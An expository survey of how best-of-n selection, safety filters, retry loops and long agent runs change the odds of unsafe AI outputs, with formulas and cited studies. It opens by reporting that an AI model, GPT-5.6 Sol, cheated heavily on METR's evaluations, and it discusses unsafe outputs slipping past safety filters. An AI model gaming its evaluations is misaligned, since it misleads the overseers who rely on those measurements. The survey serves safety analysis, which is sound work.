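An evaluation that records only whether the checker accepted an output measures u + c. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much u + c can differ from c. METR mainly reports the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

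METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even in the lowest figure, any cheats that METR missed still count as successes.

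## What happens when the best of n outputs is selected?

A retry loop returns the first output that passes its checker. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Best-of-n always returns something, even if all n outputs are bad.

### Where the unsafe outputs rank

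Suppose all of a model's possible outputs for one prompt are ranked from lowest to highest score, with no ties. The unsafe outputs have total probability p and sit together just below quantile q. A single draw then lands at or below the highest-scoring unsafe output with probability q, and below all the unsafe outputs with probability q − p.

Best-of-n returns an unsafe output if the highest-scoring draw is an unsafe one. All n draws must then land at or below the top unsafe output, which has probability q^n. This includes the cases where they all land below the unsafe outputs, so we have to subtract (q − p)^n:

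P(selected output is unsafe) = q^n − (q − p)^n.

For p = 0.001, the formula gives these risks:

| Position of the unsafe outputs | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Just below the top 1% (q = 0.99) | 0.1% | 0.91% | 3.5% | 0.003% |
| Just below the top 10% (q = 0.9) | 0.1% | 0.39% | 0.0003% | practically 0 |
| Lowest scores (q = 0.001) | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

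If the unsafe outputs have the highest scores, best-of-n returns an unsafe output whenever at least one of the n draws is unsafe, which is the highest probability of an unsafe result possible with n calls. If they have the lowest scores, it returns an unsafe output only when every draw is unsafe.

In between, the risk is about np × q^(n−1) for small p, so selection raises the risk if q is above n^(−1/(n−1)) and lowers it if q is below. The break-even point is 0.5 for two candidates, 0.77 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred. With 100 candidates, selection therefore makes unsafe outputs more common only if they rank in roughly the top 5%. At q = 0.99, the risk peaks at around 95 candidates, then falls because larger samples are more likely to include a safe output from the top 1%.

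Suppose a scorer ranks outputs from model B in the running example, with correct code highest, then unsafe code, then harmless failures. On the easy task, 30% of outputs are correct, so q is 0.7, and the risk of selecting unsafe code from 100 candidates is less than one in a quadrillion. On the hard task, only 0.01% are correct, so q is 0.9999 and the risk is 9.4%. That risk peaks at 72% with about 2,400 candidates, then falls. On a hard task, the scorer therefore also has to rank harmless failures above unsafe code, so that the system returns a harmless failure when none of the candidates is correct.

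### How much more likely an output can become

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it, so selection can raise that output's probability by at most a factor of n, whichever scorer is used. The same bound holds for any set of outputs.

The bound also follows from an exact formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). If a single draw scores at or below output y with probability F, and strictly below it with probability F⁻, then best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n, which is the selection formula for a single output. This probability equals the original probability of y, F − F⁻, multiplied by a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so it is at most n times the original.

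Researchers usually measure how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution and Q the distribution after selection, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y)/P(y)),

with natural logarithms. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is at most n, so the divergence is at most log n. Beirami and colleagues prove the tighter bound

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

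which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 3.6 for a hundred.

To see where this comes from, suppose each output is so rare that the n draws almost never contain the same one twice. If v is the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below the selected one, then v has density n·v^(n−1), which is also the ratio Q/P for the selected output. The average of log v under this density is −1/n, so the average of log(Q/P) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

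Many earlier papers treated the formula as always exact. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, no matter how many candidates it draws, but the formula's value grows without limit.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

The KL divergence is used to limit how far a model moves from the original, on the theory that a model that stays close keeps most of its abilities. But the formula depends only on n, not on the scorer. Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 whether it makes an unsafe output 95 times as likely or nearly eliminates it. The total variation distance between best-of-100 and a single call has the same problem, because it is about 0.945 with any scorer.

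The divergence is also insensitive to rare outputs, because it weights each one by its probability and counts only the logarithm of the increase. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and everything else becomes slightly less likely, the KL divergence is only 0.00036, about a ten-thousandth of the divergence of best-of-100. But a service with a million requests a day would produce that output about 100 times a day instead of once.

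### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Some systems draw n candidates, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining one that a reward model scores highest. If nothing passes the filter, they return nothing. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term safety hacking for cases where the returned output passes the filter but is unsafe. How often this happens depends on how many unsafe outputs pass the filter and how highly the reward model scores them relative to the safe ones.

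Their simplest example has two possible outputs, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The filter scores outputs from 0 to 1 and accepts any score of at least b. It correctly gives the safe output a 1, but it gives the unsafe output exactly b when it should give 0, so both pass. The two outputs are equally useful, but the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. Best-of-n therefore returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

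The filter in this example looks accurate, with a root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs of b√ε, or 0.03 for ε = 0.001 and b = 0.95. Yet with 4,603 candidates, the system returns the unsafe output 99% of the time. Reducing ε can make the average error arbitrarily small, but a large enough n still makes failure almost certain, and the n required grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a fixed n, the risk is at most nε, so a filter that rarely lets unsafe outputs through protects a system with a limited number of candidates.

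The general theorem compares how safe and unsafe outputs are spread over the highest reward scores. Let s(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let h(t) be the same probability for unsafe draws. If no safe candidate scores above t and at least one unsafe candidate does, the system returns an unsafe output. The risk is therefore at least

(1 − s(t))^n − (1 − s(t) − h(t))^n

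for every t, which is the selection formula with q = 1 − s(t) and p = h(t). Wachi and colleagues show that the risk tends to 1 if there are thresholds tₙ such that, as n grows,

n × s(tₙ) → 0 and n × h(tₙ) → ∞.

In words, a score cutoff can be chosen for each n so that, as n grows, the expected number of safe candidates above it goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. This happens if some unsafe outputs score higher than any safe output can. It also happens if the reward model's errors are roughly normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, and true quality varies only within a limited range. If safe outputs dominate the top of the scale instead, a similar argument shows that the risk tends to zero. The theorem assumes independent draws for a fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover agents that use the scores of earlier attempts to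 write new ones.

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of outputs were safe and passed a filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as widely spread for unsafe outputs as for safe ones. When at least one candidate passed the filter, the selected output was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When the researchers made the spreads equal, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

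The effect was much smaller with real language models. The experiment used 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier judged which of the accepted answers were actually unsafe. The share of unsafe results rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Cases where no safe answer was available accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of that 13.4%, and in the rest an unsafe answer outscored every safe one.

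With another reward model, Skywork, in place of Beaver, and the same answers and filter, selection lowered the share from 9.1% to 6.8%. A test of the filter alone could not have predicted this reversal. The classifier makes mistakes, and 256 candidates are too few to confirm a theorem about very large n. But the comparison shows that the ranking alone can determine whether selection raises or lowers the risk.

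### When selection makes a system safer

If the scorer ranks every unsafe output below every safe one, the risk is p^n. With ten candidates, a model that is unsafe half the time would then return an unsafe output about once in 1,000 prompts.

Practical results are less impressive, partly because scorers are usually designed to serve other goals as well. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested selection on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The simulated robot had to avoid obstacles and human hands in 60 tasks. At each decision, the model sampled up to 75 candidate movements, and a scorer predicted their effects over the next five control steps, weighting safety and progress equally.

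With accurate predictions, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. Some violations can remain because progress may outweigh the safety penalty and the scorer doesn't look very far ahead. With deliberately flawed predictions, the share fell only to 9.1%. In one group of tasks involving human hands, violations rose from 10% of runs with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. However, Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the problem clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

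They also tried rejecting every movement with a predicted violation, then choosing the remaining one that made the most progress. When the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 centimetres, the number of decisions that led to an unforeseen violation rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates in the same recorded situations. This is safety hacking again, since a larger pool contains more movements that wrongly look safe and also score well on progress.

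Even a good safety scorer can select only from the outputs the model produces. The factor-n bound applies to safe outputs too, so if one output in 1,000 is safe, a perfect scorer choosing from 20 candidates will select a safe one at most 2% of the time.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, found this limit in three models that reason about images. They gave the models inputs designed to get around their safety training and chose the safest of up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step. The chosen step still scored below the safety threshold the researchers had set. When they added the words "Wait, think safely" to the model's reasoning, choosing between two candidates was enough to reach the threshold. A safety scorer therefore helps most when the model already produces safe outputs fairly often.

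### Choosing n

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates, which may reduce quality only slightly. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, using the same scorer that selected it. Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises this limit only from 91% to 99%, but it means a rare output can become up to a hundred times as likely, rather than ten.

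A smaller n also limits the scorer's errors on selected outputs. Suppose a scorer has a root-mean-square error of e on the model's ordinary outputs. Selecting the best of n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the average squared error on selected outputs is at most n·e², and the root-mean-square error is at most e√n. An error of 0.03 on ordinary outputs can therefore grow to 0.3 on the best of 100.

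Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this growth to find the best n. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good answer has two parts. One shrinks as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the other grows as e√n, where e is the scorer's error. The two parts balance when n is roughly proportional to e^(−2/3), so a scorer with an eighth of the error justifies about four times as many candidates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall grows as e√n, up to logarithmic factors.

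Someone could try several values of n and stop when quality starts to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) support this approach in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by proving that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. They also give a method for finding that point from a sample of outputs with both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, which could come from a more expensive judge.

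The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too general. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe and rank just below the top 10%, and another 0.4% are unsafe and rank just below the top 0.1%. By the selection formula, the chance of selecting an unsafe output is 5.4% with one candidate, 19% with eight, 14% with 30, 54% with 400 and close to zero with 10,000. If quality means being safe, it has three turning points as the number of candidates grows, which contradicts the theorem. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without this condition, a tester who saw the risk fall between eight and 30 candidates might wrongly conclude that adding more would be safe.

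### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with a probability proportional to e raised to some multiple of its score. A multiple of zero makes every candidate equally likely, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the top candidate.

Khalaf and colleagues tested it with an artificial scorer that was accurate except on its top 5% of outputs, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, true quality was about 10% higher with the best multiple than with ordinary best-of-n. In the robot tasks, softening the choice among 75 candidates cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one type of prediction error, and from 9.5% to 7.2% for another. Khattar and colleagues found no single setting that worked best for every type of error. They also found that changing the weights for safety and progress helped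 in some tasks and did harm in others.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how much more likely any output can become, however large n gets. The rule multiplies each output's probability by a factor that increases linearly with the output's score above a cut-off, and a parameter β sets the slope. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the factor is at most 11. The rule comes from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the ratio Q/P, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so the chi-squared penalty is heavier for large increases in rare outputs. Their guarantee on answer quality doesn't get worse with more candidates, but the best β depends on the scorer's error, which the user may not know.

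Wachi and colleagues apply the same rule to the candidates that pass a safety filter. In their simulation, with β = 1, the share of unsafe results stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% with up to 8,192 candidates. But the rule also limits how much a good scorer can help. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, the rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

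Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider such limits too conservative because these also hold back unusual answers that really are better. They instead penalise individual outputs for being unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. Its prediction error on a new output measures how unusual that output is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward score.

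On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. The penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ranking by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so including the reward model lowered accuracy there. These experiments measured correctness, not safety, and the method may not catch an unsafe output that looks typical, such as ordinary code with a single security hole.

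## What happens in long loops where each output shapes the next input?

Best-of-n sampling sends the model the same prompt n times, but an agent that repairs software includes its earlier edits, its notes and the resulting error messages in its next prompt. If model B writes one line that model A would not have written, B's next prompt, and every prompt after it, may be one that A would never have received.

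A firm can bound the chance that the two runs ever diverge by comparing the models on prompts from the old model's logs. But the logs contain no record of how B behaves after the runs diverge, when it works in situations that A never reached.

### Bounding the difference at each step

The proof for N calls counts a run as diverged as soon as the two models write different text. This is too strict for an agent, since two notes with the same content usually lead to much the same work. An ε-bisimulation allows the two systems to be in different but close states, and limits how much new difference each step can add.

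Take a symmetric relation R that pairs up states. It is an ε-bisimulation if any two states s and t that it pairs have the same label and

τ(t)(R(S)) ≥ τ(s)(S) − ε, for every set of states S.

Here τ(s)(S) is the probability of moving from s into S, and R(S) is the set of states that R pairs with some member of S. Two states s and t are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation pairs them. Whatever s may do next, t then does something close to it with a probability at most ε lower. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent condition, which is that some coupling of the next moves leads to another pair in R with probability at least 1 − ε.

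The beeping machines that continue with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001 are 0.0001-bisimilar, however long they run. Their bisimulation distance is 0.0002, because it adds up the differences over the whole run.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the total variation distance between their sequences of labels over k steps is at most

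1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This is the same formula as for N calls, but the two systems now only have to stay in paired states, not identical ones. The bound is tight, because if one system never raises an alarm and another raises one with probability ε at each step, their chances of an alarm within k steps differ by exactly this amount. Bian and Abate also relate the distance to how well an observer who sees one run can guess which system produced it. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the best possible observer is right at most 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

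Most pairs of systems stay well below the bound. Bian and Abate give the example of a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity, a number between 0 and 1. They divide humidity into 1,000 bands and treat each band as a single state. Their theorem for this model limits ε to at most 0.002, which allows an error of about 0.006 in a three-day forecast. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within three days. The exact value is 0.3658, so the actual error is 0.0004.

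Some researchers use a looser definition, which compares only the probabilities of entering whole groups of linked states. Bian and Abate show that it can fail within two steps. Suppose there is a row of 1,001 states whose chance of triggering an alarm on the next step rises from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001. Neighbouring states are close, so the looser definition links the entire row into one group. A system that always moves to the first state then counts as 0.001-close to one that always moves to the last, since both are certain to enter the group. But the first system never triggers the alarm, and the second always does. A firm makes the same mistake if it updates its model 1,000 times and compares each version only with the one before. With ε-bisimulation, the tolerances for successive replacements add up, so 1,000 updates at ε = 0.001 give no guarantee that the last version behaves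 like the original.

### Loops with no fixed length

Many agents work towards a goal with no limit on the number of steps. The k-step bound is little use here, because it approaches 1 as k grows. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that are all ε-bisimilar to one another but reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. This can happen with three agents that mostly wait. The first waits forever. The other two stop waiting with probability ε at each step, after which the second reaches the goal half the time and the third always reaches it.

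There is a bound for this case if every state from which the goal is out of reach carries a special "dead end" label. When two states are still ε-bisimilar with these labels in place, their chances of reaching the goal differ by at most

ε × E[N],

where N counts the steps until the run reaches the goal or a dead end. Spork and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work in control theory, and show that it is tight. It resembles the bound for a varying number of calls. With ε = 0.001 and runs of 200 steps on average, the chances of success differ by at most 20 percentage points.

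The labels matter because they separate the agent that waits forever from the other two. A software agent could reach a dead end by deleting the only copy of a file it will need later. The agent and its monitor may both fail to notice. The bound doesn't apply if the comparison treats such a state as close to one from which the agent can still succeed.

### A distance that can jump

The undiscounted bisimulation distance has a related weakness. In an example by Fatmi and colleagues, two states are at distance 0.05, but any change to certain transition probabilities, however small, raises the distance to 1. Another pair in the same system also starts at 0.05, but its distance grows only in proportion to the change.

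For example, suppose two programs are meant to watch a server forever. One never crashes, and the other crashes at startup 5% of the time but never later, so the distance between them is 0.05. If the second program also has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each later step, it is certain to crash eventually, and the distance becomes 1.

To see this in the recursive equation, let d be the distance between the two programs after a successful startup, and ε the chance of a crash at each step. Then

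d = ε + (1 − ε)d.

For any ε above 0, the only solution is d = 1. When ε is 0, the equation reduces to d = d, and d is defined as the smallest solution, which is 0.

The distance would not jump if the second program, after surviving its startup, handed over to the same code in the same state as the reliable one. Any change to that code would then affect both systems equally. Fatmi and colleagues' exact condition is based on this idea. The distance d between two states is continuous if and only if some step-by-step coupling brings the two systems into the same state with probability 1 − d. Under any coupling, the systems show a visible difference with probability at least d, so the condition leaves no probability for runs that continue forever in two different states that merely look alike. When d is 0, the coupling must bring the systems into the same state with probability 1, and Fatmi and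 colleagues call such states robustly bisimilar.

If the condition holds, we can also estimate how far the distance can rise. Suppose every state's next-step probabilities change by at most ε in total variation. The two systems then stay on the original coupling with probability at least 1 − 2ε at each step, and once merged, they stay merged. The distance therefore rises by at most 2ε times the average number of steps before they merge or visibly differ. For ε = 0.0001 and an average of 40 steps, it rises by at most 0.008.

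A running model is part of its system's state, so a system that uses model A and one that uses model B can't merge while they depend on those models. They can merge when the run ends, or when other software takes over from the same data. If an agent never stops and never hands over its work, the distance between its versions with A and with B can be robust only if it is 1. Any smaller distance could jump after a tiny change in the probabilities.

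Fatmi and colleagues prove that tiny changes can make the distance jump up but never down. This is a problem for testers because an event that never occurred in their tests has an estimated probability of 0, and jumps occur at values like this. The theorem allows changes that create new transitions, and they leave open what happens when an engineer knows for certain which transitions are possible.

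Their algorithm finds the fragile pairs in polynomial time. It first marks all pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar. It then marks any other pair for which every best coupling of the next moves puts some probability on a marked pair, and repeats this until it finds no more. Each check is a standard minimum-cost flow problem that moves probability from one state's successors to the other's.

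Fatmi and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM, a tool for verifying systems that involve chance. In models of a protocol that resends lost data, most pairs were fragile. With one choice of labels, the distance was continuous for 15.8% of pairs in a version with 89 states and for 8.3% in one with 173 states. In a model of oscillators, it was continuous for 94.6% of pairs, and several other benchmarks had no fragile pairs at all. The check usually took no longer than computing the distances, although in one case it took 253 seconds compared with 156. These systems are much smaller than a language-model agent.

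### What discounting costs

A discount factor below 1 removes the jumps. With λ = 0.99 and a one-in-a-million chance of a crash at each step, the distance between the two server programs after startup is about 0.0001 instead of 1. But the discount also gives little weight to late failures, even guaranteed ones. At λ = 0.99, a difference at step 500 counts for only 0.7% of its full value.

The firm could choose a λ closer to 1, but λ has to be about 0.9986 for step 500 to keep half its weight. Under the bound for endless repetition, a small difference can then grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − λ), or about 720, so the bound loses most of its protection.

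Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023), in *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, reject discounting for cryptography because it shrinks the weight of later steps exponentially. A secure system would then be at a negligible distance from one that an attacker can always break after a moderate number of steps. They instead compare the systems over a fixed number of steps and give every step its full weight. The error in the calculated probabilities then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the error per step.

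Their running example compares a real combination padlock with an ideal one that no guess can open. With five digits and a new random guess at each step, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of opening the real padlock within 100 steps, but is certain to open it eventually. The two padlocks are close for 100 steps and completely different in the long run. A firm that uses this approach must limit how long its agents run, and it learns nothing about longer runs.

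### When one mistake leads to more

Total variation distance counts a run as different only once, even if it goes wrong in a hundred places. A firm that pays for every bad edit also cares about the ones after the first. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations.

Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert would also reach. Its chance of having made a mistake by step t is at most εt. But a mistake can take it into a situation the expert never reached, which it wasn't trained to handle, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Adding up these chances over a task of T steps gives about εT²/2 wrong steps, so the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length.

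With ε = 0.001, this worst case averages 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. A copy that always recovers after one wrong step would average 0.1 and 0.2. The two would look the same in a test that used only the expert's situations.

The quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), study a copy that learns by making the complete demonstrations as probable as possible. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, except with probability η,

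squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(number of candidate policies / η) / (number of demonstrations).

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, and here it applies to whole runs. It is at least as large as the total variation distance. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and η = 0.01, the total variation distance between a run of the copy and a run of the expert is at most 0.061.

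The length of the task doesn't appear in this bound. Longer tasks give the copy more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. If a wrong step carries a penalty of at most 1, the copy's extra penalty over T steps is at most 0.061T, which grows in proportion to T rather than its square. The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert. The number of candidates must also not grow too quickly with the length of the task, as it would if the copy had to learn a separate rule for every step.

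A firm that trains a cheap model on complete transcripts of its old model's work is in a similar position, but this version of the theorem doesn't cover it because the old model's outputs involve chance. A firm that buys a new model and tests it step by step on old logs has no such guarantee.

### Models that see their own errors

Language models can also become less accurate when their earlier mistakes are in the prompt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3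 and Gemma3 models, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just one error carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the long prompt. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost no trouble with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

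Feedback of this kind makes short tests misleading. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of steps when its history is clean and on 1% once the history contains an error. A test on clean histories would predict one error in 1,000 steps. The actual average is 4.3, because more than a third of those steps have an error in their history. Two models can be equally accurate on clean histories and still differ in how they react to mistakes.

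Sinha and colleagues also found ways to avoid the effect. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped models that didn't reason first, while asking them to check their own answers solved only part of the problem. But an agent can't discard earlier turns if it needs them to know what it has already done. The running-total task also lacks the variety of real work.

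### Loops that repair mistakes

The calculations so far have mostly ignored an agent's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose that at each step, sound work becomes faulty with probability e and the agent repairs faulty work with probability r. The fraction of time the work is faulty then approaches e/(e + r) as the loop gets longer.

If the chance of repairing faulty work is r = 0.1 per step, a model with a chance of error of e = 0.001 per step has faulty work 1.0% of the time, and one with e = 0.002 has it 2.0% of the time. Without repairs, the chance that the work is faulty after 1,000 steps would be 63% for the first model and 86% for the second. Repair thus keeps the gap between the models at about one percentage point instead of 23. The gap is still about ten times the difference in their error rates per step, because each mistake lasts ten steps on average. Repair also doesn't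 help when the agent can't undo the harm, as when it has already sent an email.

Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at this. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR read about 60 transcripts of agent runs. They found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes than GPT-4 1106, a 2023 version that tended to repeat failed actions. The agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where an agent may not notice that it has made a mistake.

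### Does the failure rate change during a task?

If each error makes further errors more likely, an agent should fail more often late in a task than early, but if it repairs most of its errors, its failure rate may stay level. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest possibility, that the agent fails at a constant rate per minute the task would take a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, because its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by the length of that horizon.

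Under this model, short tests can predict long runs. If two agents complete 99% and 98% of ten-minute tasks, they complete 62% and 38% of eight-hour tasks, so a difference of one percentage point grows to 24.

A constant failure rate also implies that the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. In METR's data, it was only a quarter to a sixth. This could mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. In 2026, Ord changed his view and concluded that the failure rate does fall.

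Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 200 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% on 13-minute tasks and 50% on 52-minute tasks, a ratio of about four in task length. The failure rate seems to fall only because the agent tends to fail early on tasks with the short half-life, so the runs that continue are increasingly on tasks with the long one.

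Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to survive two separate 26-minute runs as one 52-minute run. The agent in the example succeeds half the time on 52-minute tasks, so it should succeed twice in a row half the time on 26-minute tasks. If the failure rate rises during a task, the length at which the agent succeeds twice in a row half the time will be more than 26 minutes, and if the rate falls, less.

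Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear case of a falling rate in any model. A constant rate implies a ratio of 2 between the two lengths. For the strongest models, the typical ratio was 1.3 to 1.4, which points to a rising rate. In the older release, all five of these models had 95% intervals entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of the five models with enough data did. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, none of the ten strongest models in that release had an interval entirely below 2.

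The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It also treats a long task as a longer version of a short one. The same results would appear if long tasks were harder for an agent than the time humans take on them suggests. Zhao's analysis is a single-author preprint that relied heavily on AI assistants, and the data can't confirm its assumptions.

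Sinha and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that errors can cause further errors, because the researchers controlled the history directly, but it covers only a toy task. Zhao proposes running agents several times on the same real task, stopping the runs at different points, and planting errors in some of them. A firm could do this with its old and new models, and would also see how each behaves after a mistake.

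## What has been measured when real language models are sampled repeatedly?

If a prompt has probability p of producing an unsafe output, then k independent samples produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This follows from independence, so it needs no experiment for a single prompt. Researchers still have to measure how p varies from one prompt to the next, and they can infer little about that variation from the average of p.

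### Why the average misleads

Suppose the probability p that a sample is unsafe averages 0.001 over a large set of prompts, and a system draws 100 samples for each prompt. If p is the same for every prompt, 9.5% of prompts produce at least one unsafe output. If p is instead 0.1 for one prompt in a hundred and zero for the rest, the share is 1%, because almost all of the risky prompts produce an unsafe output and no others can. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the share rises to 63% in the first case and stays at 1% in the second.

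Two otherwise identical models could each be unsafe on 0.1% of single calls, with a distance between them of only 0.002 when averaged over prompts. After 100 samples per prompt, the shares of prompts with at least one unsafe output could differ by 8.5 percentage points.

If every call uses a new prompt drawn at random from the same pool, the chance of at least one unsafe output in N calls is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average risk across prompts. How the risk is spread among prompts matters only when a system resends the same prompt, as retry loops and best-of-n sampling do. If only one prompt in 100 can produce an unsafe output and each user resends a different prompt, 99 users in 100 will never get an unsafe output and the other almost certainly will.

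*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on solving problems by repeated attempts, gives a general formula for the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. It is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is a problem's chance of being solved on each try and E is the average over problems. This share can rise very slowly. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the share still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten tries, compared with 0.1% if every problem had p = 0.5.

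*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this slow decline follows a power law exactly when the density of p near zero is itself a power law. If the density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share shrinks as k^(−α). The same mathematics applies to unsafe outputs. With α = 0.4, drawing ten times as many samples reduces the share of prompts that have not yet produced an unsafe output by a factor of only 2.5. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to p and use 100 samples per query to predict the rate at 1,000. Their predictions have a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

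### Ten thousand answers to the same question

The largest direct measurement comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and asked them as written, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They generated one answer per question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each question from each of five models. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

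| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
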